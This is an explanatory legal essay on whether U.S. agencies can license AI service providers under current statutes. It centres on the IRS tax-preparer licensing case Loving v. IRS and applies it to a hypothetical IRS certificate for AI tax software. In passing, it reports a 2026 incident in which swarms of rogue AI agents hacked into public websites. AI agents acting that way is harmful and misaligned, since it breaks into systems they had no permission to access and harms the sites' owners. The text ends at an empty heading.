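# Can U.S. Agencies License AI Service Providers Under Existing Law?

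## What a license is and why an agency needs a statute to require one

AI licensing is the proposal that a company should need the government's permission before it may sell access to an AI model or a service that an AI performs. The United States has no general law requiring this permission. May an agency still forbid a company to sell an AI service until the agency approves it, if Congress has never said that it may?

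Under existing law, a federal agency generally may not require AI service providers to get a license. Agencies have only the powers that acts of Congress give them. In *Loving v. IRS*, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost its licensing requirement for paid tax preparers because the court found no such power in the law the agency relied on. But Congress has passed many laws that require permission for particular activities, from selling drugs to exporting chips, and these laws still apply when a company uses AI to do the work. Whether an agency can require a license therefore depends on what kind of permission it wants to require, and from whom.

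### Five forms of permission

People use the word "license" for arrangements that differ considerably in force. The table orders them by what happens to someone who goes without one, from the mildest consequence to the harshest.

| Form | What it asks for | What happens to someone without it |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Meeting a standard, by choice, to earn a credential | Nothing in law; they may do the same work without the credential |
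| Registration | Enrolling or carrying a number, with no test of competence | Penalties until they enroll; the agency cannot turn them away as incompetent |
| Examination | Letting inspectors look inside the business while it runs | They may open for business, but face orders or penalties if they shut the inspectors out |
| Product approval | Evidence that one product is safe or does its job | They may not sell that product, though they may sell others |
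| License | Evidence that a person or company is fit for an activity | The activity itself is illegal for them |

Product approval is a kind of license, since selling the product without it is illegal. It covers a product rather than a person or firm, as an ordinary license does.

A program's official name does not reliably show which form the program takes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a "type certificate" for each aircraft design, and manufacturers are required to have it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025), a study of how American courts would respond to AI rules, therefore treats it as a model for "approval regulation", in which a company must show that its product is safe before it may go to market.

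The opposite mistake is also possible, because a license on paper can have almost no force. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) reports that other states showed little interest, that Texas exempted many people and enforced the law lightly, and that the national exam for software engineers, which began in 2013, ended in 2019 after 81 candidates had taken it. A license from which most people are exempt works much like a certification.

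Registration is a mild form of regulation that already applies to some software developers. According to Mark and Scher, a federal appeals court in 2000 upheld a requirement that developers register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the futures-market regulator, if they market trading-advice algorithms to retail investors.

Examination gets less attention in AI debates than it deserves because it requires no decision when a product launches. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes dedicated examiners inside AI companies, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in its contractors' factories to monitor weapons production. Regulators often combine forms of oversight. A nuclear reactor's builder needs one permission to construct it and another to run it, and inspections continue after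 that.

A power to block, which is common in current bills, resembles a license but lets a company release its product unless the government steps in. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting such a power in September 2026, with a right for the company to challenge the decision in federal court. If the agency does nothing, the company may release its product under a power to block but not under a license, which also puts the burden of proof on the seller. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, who favor licensing high-risk AI, describe the products as unlawful until the company has "proven otherwise". Understaffing at the agency therefore lets dangerous products through under a power to block and holds up safe ones under a license.

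### What a license could attach to

An AI service usually involves at least three parties. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a general model and sells access to it. Another company builds on that model and sells an AI that does professional work, such as preparing tax returns, reading scans, drafting contracts or giving investment advice. And a human professional may use the result. (Sometimes the developer sells the professional service as well, and then one firm fills two of these roles.)

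Suppose a doctor photographs a patient's mole and asks an AI product whether it looks cancerous. The doctor already needs a state license, with or without AI, because professions in the United States are licensed mostly under state law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may be able to demand evidence from the company that sells the product before the sale, because an act of Congress gives the FDA power over medical devices, and software sold to diagnose disease can count as one. The developer of the underlying model needs no license. Device law depends largely on the seller's intended use, and the developer sold a model that can do many other tasks, such as writing code, without intending it for any particular one. Mark and Scher find that no federal agency has specific authority over the capabilities of AI as such.

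The answers are different for a tax return than for a mole. A human who prepares other people's returns for money needs no federal license, because the courts struck down that requirement in *Loving*.

A developer could need a license at different stages. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses licenses for the specialized hardware, the creation of a "frontier" model (one of the most capable) and its dissemination. Mark and Scher look at training, the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and access through an online interface. The stage matters because a company can switch off online access if a regulator withdraws its permission, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

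### Where an agency's power comes from

Congress passes an act that creates an agency or gives an existing one a new job. Because Congress cannot hand over lawmaking itself, the act must include what the Supreme Court calls an "intelligible principle", a standard to guide the agency. The agency then writes a rule, ordinarily by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and issuing a final version with its reasons. The rule binds people much as a statute does, but only within the limits of the act. Anyone the rule injures may sue, and the judge will ask where in the act Congress gave the agency the power to issue it.

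For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted any permissible agency reading of a statute that was silent or unclear. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency. An agency's view still carries some weight if it is persuasive, which Mark and Scher say depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the statute, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has held the same view over time. An agency that newly reads a decades-old act as letting it license AI would have trouble with consistency, because it would have to explain why it had not found that power before. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also require clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a general approval scheme for AI would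 trigger this doctrine.

If an agency lacks statutory authority to require a license, the court sets the rule aside or orders the agency to stop enforcing it, regardless of how badly the public needs the program. A judge may think that incompetent tax preparers do real harm and still strike down the rule that would have required them to pass a test. Companies that ignored the requirement then owe nothing for it, and those that complied usually cannot recover the money they spent.

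A presidential order cannot substitute for a statute, because a president can tell an agency how to use the powers it has but cannot add to them. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write national standards for AI. NIST's statute gives it broad power to write standards and to work with industry on voluntary ones, but no power to enforce them or penalize anyone who departs from them. NIST therefore could not have turned its AI standards into a licensing requirement.

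The memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, written while that order was still in force, surveyed eleven groups of existing laws for powers that might help the government track and license frontier models and the hardware behind them. Its "short answer" on whether those laws could support a full licensing regime was "no". It did find a collection of partial powers, with the Defense Production Act (a Korean War law that lets the president direct some industrial production) and export controls near the top of the list. The survey deliberately included laws that the government would be unlikely to use, or that would face serious challenge in court, which makes its negative answer more convincing.

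Licensing rules most often fail because the agency lacks statutory authority, but a rule with that authority can still be struck down if the agency skips a required step in the rulemaking or the license violates the Constitution. In the 1990s, the government required Daniel Bernstein to get an export license before publishing an encryption program he had written as an academic project. He argued that the requirement restrained his speech, and a federal district court agreed, even though the government had the power to control exports.

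### Who has asked for AI licensing, and who opposes it

The best-known early request for AI licensing came from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged the Senate to create an agency that would license AI companies and punish those that did wrong, though eight days later he warned that OpenAI might leave the European Union because of overregulation there. Scholars gave a fuller argument for licensing. Regulation ordinarily follows harm, as when the FAA was created in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, an example Mark and Scher cite. But if a sufficiently capable AI system could do irreparable damage, regulators would need to act before an accident happened.

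Zhang (2024) argued against licensing in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*. Chatbot companies already have a reason to fix products that mislead or insult users, because those users can leave for a competitor. A license requirement would keep out start-ups that cannot afford it and protect the large firms already in the market. The argument about start-ups has held up better than the one about competition. Zhang was writing about hateful content, bias and misinformation in chatbot output, where the person harmed is often the customer. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were writing to their leaders about swarms of rogue AI agents that had hacked into public websites. Competition for customers does little for the owners of those websites, because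 they were not choosing between chatbots.

The calls multiplied that month, after the agent incidents and after current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic went public with their fears. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) asked for a new agency comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but doubted that Congress could still make it independent of the president. That doubt gives people who otherwise favor licensing a reason to hesitate, since whoever controls the agency decides which companies may sell. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as the companies allow. Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce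 secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). None of these proposals would create a license in the strict sense, though people on both sides often argue as if they would.

Opponents in Washington talk mostly about growth and China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, said China would not hold back its own industry, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them.

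Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same oddity, arguing that industries so rarely ask for their own regulation that the request should end the debate about whether government must act. Zhang's argument suggests a less flattering explanation, that a costly license can suit a company large enough to pay for it. A company may sincerely fear its product and also see that the rules would hurt smaller rivals more, so its request for a license is weak evidence of whether the license is a good idea.

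The administration's actions have been less clear than its statements. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes an unpublished White House framework for AI models as de facto licensing, meaning that the government controls who may release a product without a licensing law that authorizes it to do so. Congress has begun to consider such a law. On December 3, 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government block dangerous models without requiring approval for every release. Schiff's bill had no Republican sponsor, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so its supporters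 will have to reintroduce it.

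## How the IRS license for tax preparers was built and struck down

In June 2009, without waiting for Congress, the IRS began a review of paid tax preparers, and in January 2010 it recommended regulating them. Lawyers and accountants had professional rules to follow, but in most states anyone else could prepare returns for pay without training or a test. In June 2011 the Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, turned the recommendation into a binding rule.

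### What the program required

The Treasury Department's *Regulations Governing Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* (2011) created the title "registered tax return preparer". To earn it, a person had to be at least eighteen, pass an exam on individual returns, pass a check of their tax record and past conduct, and hold a PTIN, the identification number that every paid preparer must put on the returns they prepare. The PTIN cost $64.25 a year, of which $50 went to the IRS and the rest to a contractor. Keeping the title required 15 hours of classes a year, including two on ethics. The Treasury estimated that 600,000 to 700,000 people would seek it.

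Despite the word "registered", this was a license. Once the exam became available, the IRS would, with narrow exceptions, give a PTIN only to lawyers, certified public accountants (CPAs), enrolled agents (tax specialists who have passed a separate IRS exam) and registered preparers. Someone who failed the exam would therefore get no number and could not lawfully prepare returns for pay. The IRS had attached a test of competence to a number that had previously only identified preparers.

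Lawyers, CPAs and enrolled agents did not need the new title because they already answered to the IRS under Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for people who practice before the agency. Their unlicensed staff could skip the exam as long as a supervisor signed the return. People who certified that they prepared no individual returns could also skip it for the time being. The Treasury considered exempting people who had prepared returns accurately for years but decided against it.

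Software makers were also outside the rule, which applied only to individuals. The IRS's *Return Preparer Review* (2009) had reported that paid preparers and consumer tax software together accounted for over 80 percent of individual returns for 2007 and 2008. It proposed competency tests for preparers, but for software it proposed a task force to study the risks. CCIA (2010), a trade group for computer and communications companies, welcomed this difference in treatment. A preparer could therefore lose their livelihood over a mistake that would have no consequence under the program for a company whose software made the same mistake on the same form.

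The three biggest storefront chains, H&R Block, Jackson Hewitt and Liberty Tax, supported the plan, as did the American Institute of CPAs, according to The Progressive Accountant's *Tax Chains, AICPA Welcome Preparer Regulations*. In *Testimony of Dan Alban*, Alban (2014), the lead lawyer for the preparers who sued, added Intuit, which makes TurboTax, to the list of supporters and said that the accountants' institute had lobbied for the exemption covering supervised staff. He had good reason to stress these points. Still, Intuit stood to gain, because the rule would have raised the costs of the human preparers who compete with TurboTax without raising TurboTax's own.

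Alban also told the Senate that the number of preparers fell from over one million in 2010 to under 800,000 in 2012, with the smallest businesses leaving fastest. The exam can explain at most part of that drop, since nobody had to pass it before the end of 2013. Some people may have quit rather than study for it, but the PTIN fee and a new electronic filing requirement also began in those years.

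### The statute behind it

The Treasury relied on section 330 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code for its authority. Congress passed the original version in July 1884, in a War Department appropriation for horses and other property lost in military service. It let the Treasury secretary decide which agents and attorneys to recognize as representatives of people with claims against the government. The secretary could require these representatives to have good character and be competent to help claimants with the "presentation of their cases".

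Congress shortened the wording in 1982. The secretary may now "regulate the practice of representatives of persons before the Department of the Treasury". Before admitting a representative to practice, the secretary may require good character, a good reputation, the qualifications needed to provide a valuable service, and "competency to advise and assist persons in presenting their cases". The secretary may also fine, suspend or disbar representatives who are incompetent or dishonest.

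Nobody in the case disputed that the IRS could use this power over a lawyer or accountant who argues a taxpayer's side in an audit. The 2011 rule extended it to people who only fill in forms. The rule redefined "practice before the Internal Revenue Service" to include preparing and filing documents. The Treasury then reasoned that preparers practice before the IRS because preparing a return is practice. That reasoning was circular, since the Treasury had written the definition itself.

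Three preparers sued with the help of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that opposes occupational licensing. Sabina Loving ran a storefront business on the South Side of Chicago. Elmer Kilian, of Eagle, Wisconsin, had prepared his neighbors' returns at his dining room table for more than thirty years. John Gambino was a financial planner in New Jersey. Loving told the court that she would have to raise her prices, and the two men said they would probably stop preparing returns. They won before a trial judge in January 2013 and in February 2014 before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules.

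### The appeals court's six grounds

In *Sabina Loving, et al v. IRS, et al*, Kavanaugh (2014), then a D.C. Circuit judge and now a Supreme Court justice, wrote for a unanimous panel and gave six reasons why section 330 does not cover tax preparers. The reasons differ a good deal in strength, so anyone who wants to apply the case to another agency needs to know which of them could have decided it alone.

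In law, the word "representative" ordinarily means an agent who can bind someone else, and tax preparers cannot bind their clients. The taxpayer still signs the return and submits it in their own name. The IRS's own rules used the word the same way, requiring anyone who represented a taxpayer before the agency to have a formal power of attorney, which preparers do not usually obtain. Taxpayers could also name someone to discuss a return with the IRS while it was being processed, but the instructions warned that this person could not "represent you before the IRS". The government said in its opening brief that there could be no serious dispute that preparers were representatives, but did not explain why.

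This ground was enough to defeat the rule. Section 330 gives the Treasury power over representatives, so if preparers are not representatives, the section does not cover them, however broadly a court reads the rest of it.

Kavanaugh accepted that preparing returns could be a kind of "practice", particularly when the preparer gives advice. But practice *before* a court or an agency ordinarily means taking part in an investigation, hearing or other proceeding in which officials decide something. Filing a return involves no such proceeding. The taxpayer works out the tax and pays it, and if the IRS disagrees, it makes its own assessment without inviting the preparer to argue. The taxpayer appoints a representative only when an audit or appeal begins.

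The clause about "presenting their cases" also suggests that section 330 does not cover tax preparers, since a person who files a return has no case yet. The IRS replied that the section's four qualifications were alternatives, so it could demand good character from one group and skill in presenting cases from another. The court refused to read "and" as "or". But it gave the clause limited weight, because the secretary "may" require these qualifications and does not have to.

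This ground would also have defeated the rule on its own. It goes further than the point about representatives, because even a preparer who held a power of attorney would be outside the statute while filling in an ordinary return. But it is slightly less secure because, as Kavanaugh acknowledged, the scope of practice before an agency varies with the context.

The 1884 statute referred to agents, attorneys and claimants, and to the presentation of cases. The current phrase, "representatives of persons", sounds broader, but Congress stated in the 1982 act that it was revising the wording "without substantive change". The newer phrase therefore does not support an argument that Congress widened the law.

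The age of the 1884 act matters less than the preparers' supporters have sometimes suggested. Alban (2021) called it the "Dead Horse Act" and emphasized that it is older than the income tax. But an old statute can govern a new activity if its words fit, and the IRS lawfully uses this one to discipline lawyers in income tax disputes, which the Congress of 1884 did not foresee. The act did not cover return preparation because its words did not fit that work.

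Over the decades after it enacted section 330, Congress passed a series of narrow penalties for tax preparers, covering conduct such as failing to sign a return or knowingly understating a client's tax. It raised one of them as late as 2011. Congress would have had little reason to pass these laws if section 330 had always let the IRS penalize any incompetent or disreputable preparer. That inference is reasonable but not enough to decide a case by itself. Kavanaugh conceded that later Congresses' beliefs about an earlier statute can be a hazardous guide to its meaning, and he gave the point only "some significance".

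The IRS was claiming authority, for the first time, over hundreds of thousands of people in a multibillion-dollar industry. Kavanaugh relied on *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, the 2000 decision in which the Supreme Court rejected the claim that Congress had implicitly given the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. He wrote that Congress had not meant to put "such a large elephant in such a small mousehole". The scale of a license doesn't make it unlawful if Congress has plainly authorized it, but it does lead courts to require clearer statutory language, which section 330 lacked.

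Of the six grounds, this one has grown most in importance since 2014. It was an early application of what courts now call the major questions doctrine, and Kavanaugh said only that it strengthened a conclusion he had already reached from the text. Courts have since used the doctrine more aggressively. According to Alban, nearly fifty court opinions had cited *Loving* by 2021, including one that struck down the national ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

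For 125 years, no administration had read the statute as letting the IRS license tax preparers. In 2005 the head of the IRS's criminal investigators told Congress that the agency did not consider preparers to be representing others before it. At the same hearing, the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who speaks for taxpayers inside the IRS, testified that the agency had no authority to license them. In April 2009, two months before the review began, the IRS wrote in a publication that just preparing a return was not practice before the agency and that anyone could do it.

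The IRS's past conduct is evidence against the new reading, but it doesn't prove the reading wrong, because an agency may change its mind. The court found the IRS's long silence "rather telling". In light of the statute's text, history, structure and context, it concluded that the agency had never adopted this reading before because the reading was incorrect.

The meaning of "representatives" or the meaning of "practice before" could thus defeat the rule on its own, and the other four grounds made those two harder for the IRS to overcome. The weakness of some grounds should not reassure an agency today, since the IRS lost even while *Chevron* was still in force. Kavanaugh found section 330 clear enough that no deference was due, and added that the IRS's reading would have failed as unreasonable anyway.

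### How the trial judge reached the same result

The trial judge, James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, had decided *Loving et al v. Internal Revenue Service et al* on narrower grounds. He gave three reasons and left open whether any one of them would have been enough.

He began with the clause about helping people present their cases, which the appeals court would later treat cautiously. He read it as defining what representatives do, and therefore what "practice" means throughout the section. Filing a return could not count as practice, because the taxpayer has no dispute with the IRS at that point. He did not rely on the dictionary meaning of "representative", which became the first ground on appeal.

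His other reasons came from the tax code. He counted at least ten penalties aimed at preparers, with fines starting at $50 for offenses such as leaving a return unsigned. Section 330 would have let the IRS fine preparers up to everything they had earned from the same conduct. He held that a general power like this cannot displace a detailed set of specific ones.

Another provision lets the IRS ask a federal court to ban a preparer from the business, but only if the preparer has broken the rules repeatedly and a milder order would not work. If the IRS could "disbar" preparers under section 330, it would rarely need a court order. Boasberg acknowledged that a neighboring provision weakened this argument. It lets the IRS seek court orders against lawyers and accountants, whom it can already disbar, so Congress does sometimes create overlapping remedies. But the IRS had not mentioned that provision,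 and he declined to make the argument on its behalf.

Boasberg ruled against the IRS almost entirely on the text of the statutes. He found the legislative history unclear, and he called the IRS's change of position irrelevant because the preparers had not argued that the change was arbitrary. He also did not count the program's scale against it. The appeals court weighed all three in the preparers' favor.

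Boasberg also rejected the IRS's claim that every agency has inherent power, even without a statute, to decide who may practice before it. Other agencies may be tempted to make the same argument. He answered that when Congress has defined a power specifically, as it did in section 330, the agency cannot rely on a general one.

### The best case for the IRS

Five former IRS commissioners, who had served at various times between 1961 and 2002 under presidents of both parties, filed a brief supporting the program. Tax Notes' *Former IRS Commissioners File Brief With D.C. Circuit in Preparer Oversight Case* names them as Mortimer Caplin, Sheldon Cohen, Lawrence Gibbs, Fred Goldberg and Charles Rossotti.

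Their best textual argument was that section 330 lets the Treasury check whether representatives are competent to "advise and assist" people, which is what preparers do. Miller & Chevalier's *Larry Gibbs Quoted in Tax Notes Today Regarding IRS Authority to Implement* summarizes an interview in which Gibbs made this point, saying that taxpayers hire preparers for their knowledge and that the advice ends up in the return. This seems to describe the work accurately, and Kavanaugh granted that a preparer "certainly assists" the taxpayer. But the statute refers to competence to advise and assist people *in presenting their cases*, and the government never argued on appeal that preparing a return amounts to that.

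A lawyer could try to close this gap by comparing a taxpayer who seeks a refund to the owner of a lost horse in 1884, since both ask the Treasury for money. A contributor to Tax Notes who had helped prepare the commissioners' brief made this comparison, but admitted that it worked better for refunds than for returns on which the taxpayer owes money. He found it hard to believe that Congress would want the IRS to supervise preparers for one kind of return and not the other. That is a fair objection to a split rule, but if the comparison covers only refunds, it cannot support a license for everyone who prepares returns. The comparison also does not solve the problem with "representatives", because a preparer who helps with a refund claim still has no authority to bind the client.

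The IRS also argued from the law's purpose. It audits only a fraction of returns, so far more people depend on a competent preparer than on a competent advocate. The agency saw no reason for Congress to let it test the few who handle disputes but not the many who create them. Boasberg compared tax returns to wills. Any adult of sound mind may draft a will, but only a lawyer admitted to the court may represent someone in a lawsuit over it. A legislature can sensibly regulate who handles the dispute without regulating who prepares the document.

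Badly prepared tax returns can cost poor families a great deal, because much of their government help comes through the tax system. The commissioners' brief cited IRS material on the earned income tax credit, a payment for low-paid workers. The credit's rules about qualifying children are easy to get wrong. Harak and Wu (2013) also backed the IRS in *Sabina Loving et al. v. United States et al*, a brief for consumer and community tax groups, and pointed out that many states regulate hairdressers more heavily than tax preparers.

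The evidence of harm was suggestive but thin. Government investigators posed as customers in two studies and found serious errors in most of the returns they received. As Alban pointed out, the studies covered only 19 and 28 preparers, and neither included lawyers or accountants for comparison. Investigators in the first study visited only chain offices, so that study could not show that independent preparers like Kilian did worse than the firms that supported the license. Loving's customers were mostly poor, and she expected to charge them more if she had to comply.

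Both courts accepted that regulating preparers might be good policy, but held that this did not expand the IRS's authority under the statute. Public support did not change the outcome either, although 98 percent of those who commented on oversight during the IRS's review had wanted more of it. When the IRS asked Boasberg to leave the program running during the appeal, it told him that it had set up 250 testing centers, that the rollout had cost over $50 million, and that nearly 100,000 preparers had signed up for the exam. He refused, and asked why preparers should keep paying into a system that the court had found unlawful.

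### What survived, and why

Two weeks after his main decision, Boasberg issued an order clarifying that the IRS could still require a PTIN from everyone who prepares returns for pay. The requirement survived because Congress had specifically authorized the number in the tax code, and the preparers had not challenged it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Loving v. IRS* (2013). However, the IRS could no longer refuse the number to people who had not passed the exam.

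This order reduced the license to a registration requirement. The IRS reopened its online PTIN system and, in July 2013, refunded the exam fees. Boasberg had also noted that the testing centers could stay open for preparers who wanted a credential to set them apart, and the IRS later created a similar voluntary program.

The dispute over the PTIN fee lasted longer. The Treasury had justified the fee in 2011 by saying that a PTIN gave its holder the valuable right to prepare returns for pay. After *Loving* that reasoning looked weak, because the IRS could no longer reserve the work for people it had approved. A group of preparers sued for refunds and won in the trial court in 2017. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Montrois v. United States* (2019), relying on a 1952 law that lets agencies charge for a service they provide to a particular person. The court held that the IRS still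 provided such a service, because preparers could put a PTIN on returns instead of their Social Security numbers, which protected them from identity theft. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the IRS had charged too much.

*Montrois* shows that an agency's authority depends on the exact power it claims. One statute let the IRS require tax preparers to have an identification number and another let it charge for the number, but the agency still could not use the number to judge their competence.

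*Ridgely v. Lew* (2014) limited the IRS's authority further than *Loving* in some respects. Gerald Ridgely was a CPA, and section 330 plainly covered him when he represented clients in a dispute. Circular 230 restricted his use of contingent fees, which are a share of whatever refund the client receives. He objected to the restriction as it applied to "ordinary refund claims", which a taxpayer files after the original return but before any audit begins. Five months after the appeals court ruled in *Loving*, a trial judge held that the IRS could not regulate contingent fees for these claims, because an accountant who prepares one is not yet practicing before the agency.

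So the power in section 330 depends on what a person is doing, not on their profession. It doesn't cover an accountant who is preparing a refund claim, but it does cover the same accountant defending that claim in an audit. The decision also rules out the comparison with the claims of 1884, because a refund request is the closest modern equivalent to a claim for a lost horse, and helping someone write one was still not practice.

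The 2011 rules stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations long after the courts had blocked them. The Treasury did not propose deleting the provisions on registered preparers until December 2024, when it also proposed revising the contingent-fee rule. Checking whether a federal license is in force therefore requires reading the court decisions as well as the printed rule. CPA Trendlines' *Major Changes to Circular 230* quotes a preparer who was sorry to lose the title. The preparer said it gave clients confidence and feared being moved into the voluntary program, which requires less education.

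Boasberg and Kavanaugh both wrote that Congress could still pass the license into law. Proposals such as the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act would give the IRS new authority over preparers.

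## How to test a statute, using an IRS certificate for AI tax services as the example

Suppose the IRS, worried about AI products that prepare tax returns badly, adopts a rule that no company may sell AI tax preparation without an IRS certificate. Despite its name, the certificate would be a license, because selling without one would be illegal. To defend the rule in court, the IRS would have to show which act of Congress allows it.

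Seven steps help predict the outcome. They follow the reasoning in the D.C. Circuit's *Loving v. Internal Revenue Service* (2014) and in Supreme Court decisions since 2000, and they also apply to other agencies.

1. Write down whom the rule binds and what it forbids. Then find the words in the statute that cover that person and that act.
2. Find the operative verb, which is the word for what the agency may do ("license", "approve", "regulate", "prescribe").
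3. Look for the machinery of a license: an application, a standard for granting it, a way to deny or revoke it, and a hearing for people who lose it.
4. List the narrower laws on the same subject and check whether the agency's reading would leave them with nothing to do.
5. Find out how the agency has read the statute in the past.
6. Measure the scale of the power that the agency claims.
7. Ask whether Congress expressly left this point for the agency to decide.

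Some of these steps matter more than others. If the statute's words do not cover the person or the act, or its verb is too weak to support the rule, the rule fails regardless of the other steps. Licensing machinery, narrower laws and past practice help a court interpret ambiguous words. The rule's scale affects how clear the words have to be.

### Whom the rule binds and what it forbids

The hypothetical rule forbids companies to sell software that prepares returns. The IRS's best-known statute, section 330 of Title 31, covers "representatives of persons" who practice before the Treasury, which raises the question of whether software can be a representative.

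The definitions that the D.C. Circuit collected in *Loving* all describe someone with power to act for another, such as a union acting for workers or an executor acting for an estate. Software cannot hold that power, because it is not a legal person. When a program places an order automatically, contract law treats the order as the act of whoever deployed the program. The company that sells tax software could hold the power, since a corporation can be an agent, but tax software companies do not normally ask for it. The customer approves, signs and submits the return.

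An AI agent that answers an IRS audit notice for the taxpayer is a harder case. Its work looks much more like practice before the agency, because the IRS is deciding something and the AI is arguing the taxpayer's side. However, the Treasury's rules already reserve this work, with narrow exceptions, for qualified individuals such as lawyers and accountants. A company that sold this service would be breaking those rules, and the IRS would not need a new certificate to stop it. If the taxpayer only uses the AI to draft a reply and then signs it, the taxpayer is representing themselves.

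Another term in the tax code, "tax return preparer", fits AI companies better. In *Rev. Rul. 85-189* (1985), a published interpretation of the tax law, the IRS considered a company that sold a program for completing the 1983 individual return. The program explained each entry, worked out which deductions and credits the customer could take, and printed the figures. The company had not updated it for a change in the depreciation rules, so a customer who used it without help paid too little tax.

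The IRS decided that the company was a preparer, although nobody at the company had seen the customer's return. The test was whether the program gave substantive tax instructions or only mechanical help, such as typing. This program gave substantive instructions because it applied the tax law to the customer's facts.

An AI that interviews a customer and decides which credits apply does at least as much as the 1983 program did, so by the same reasoning its seller is a preparer if someone pays for the service. A general chatbot is a harder case because the statute covers people who prepare returns for compensation, and a subscriber who asks it one question about a home office is paying for general access. That distinction is weaker if the chatbot then completes the whole return, and the 1985 ruling does not settle whether its seller is a preparer in that case.

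A company that counts as a preparer can be penalized, but it doesn't need permission to operate. According to the ruling, the software company could owe a penalty if its negligence caused a customer to understate their tax, and it could be prosecuted for misusing customers' information. The IRS excused it from other duties, including putting an identifying number on the return, because it had taken no part in preparing that return.

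The ruling weakens the case for a certificate. *Loving* held that section 330 does not cover preparers, so the more clearly an AI company is a preparer, the less it looks like a representative.

### The verb

Section 330 lets the Treasury "regulate" practice, but that verb is so broad that it proves little. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), six Supreme Court justices rejected the president's claim that an emergency power to "regulate" imports let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the dictionary meaning of "regulate" covers much of what a government does day to day. He then looked at how Congress uses the word across federal law. The government could not name one statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. It conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but may not tax it.

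The same search works for licensing, where an agency is in a better position than the president was in the tariff case. The emergency law in that case allows the president to act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", and Section 330 refers to "admitting" representatives to practice. A license is also closer to ordinary regulation than a tax is, since it amounts to a ban with an exception for people the agency approves. In the tariff case, the government argued that a power to prohibit imports must include the milder power to tax them, and the Court answered that taxes are different in kind from prohibitions. An agency with a power to prohibit could make the same argument for a license with more success.

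The verb in section 330 is therefore strong enough to support an IRS certificate, but it applies to representatives and their practice, not to sellers of software.

The IRS could look for another statute. The tax code requires a return to carry whatever identifying number the agency prescribes for its preparer. That supports registration, because the stated purpose of the number is to identify the preparer. Another provision lets the Treasury write "all needful rules" for enforcing the tax code, but those rules must enforce something already in the code, and nothing there makes it illegal to sell tax software without approval.

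The words around a verb can broaden its meaning. In 1976 the Supreme Court let the president charge license fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust" imports. Roberts distinguished that case in 2026 because the older statute also let the president take whatever action he deemed necessary, and because it mentioned duties nearby. Neither the section on preparers' numbers nor section 330 contains language as open-ended.

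### The machinery of a license

When Congress wants an agency to license people, it usually provides for an application, a standard for an official to judge it by, and a procedure for refusing or revoking permission. Section 330 has most of these features, including qualifications for admission and disbarment after notice and a chance to be heard. The provisions on tax return preparers have none of them. They impose duties and fines and let the government go to court.

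So a licensing system exists, but it covers a different group of people. Extending it to AI services is risky, as *Gonzales v. Oregon* showed in 2006. Under the Controlled Substances Act, doctors who prescribe certain drugs must register with the attorney general, who can deny or revoke the registration if it is against the public interest. (Congress called this registration, but it works as a license because the attorney general can refuse it on such grounds.) Oregon's voters had legalized doctor-assisted suicide for dying patients. In 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft declared that prescribing drugs for this purpose was not legitimate medicine and that doctors who did it could lose their registration.

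The Supreme Court ruled against the attorney general 6 to 3. Congress had told him to weigh five factors when he judged a doctor's registration, and Ashcroft did not go through them in his declaration. Congress had also left medical judgments largely to the health secretary. The majority did not believe Congress had meant to let the attorney general decide what counts as medicine through a provision about registering doctors.

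The IRS would face the same objection if it used its numbering system to judge AI products. The power to keep a list of preparers, even one with some grounds for removal, does not include the power to decide how they must do their work.

Even an express licensing power has limits. In his concurring opinion in the tariff case, Justice Neil Gorsuch described an 1857 decision about Cahaba, a town in Alabama whose charter let it license liquor sellers. The town set the price of a license at $1,000, then fined and later jailed James Burnett, who had not bought one. The court sided with Burnett because the price amounted to a ban, which the charter had not authorized. An agency with clear power to license an AI service could similarly lose if it set a standard no product could meet, such as making no errors.

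### Narrower laws and past practice

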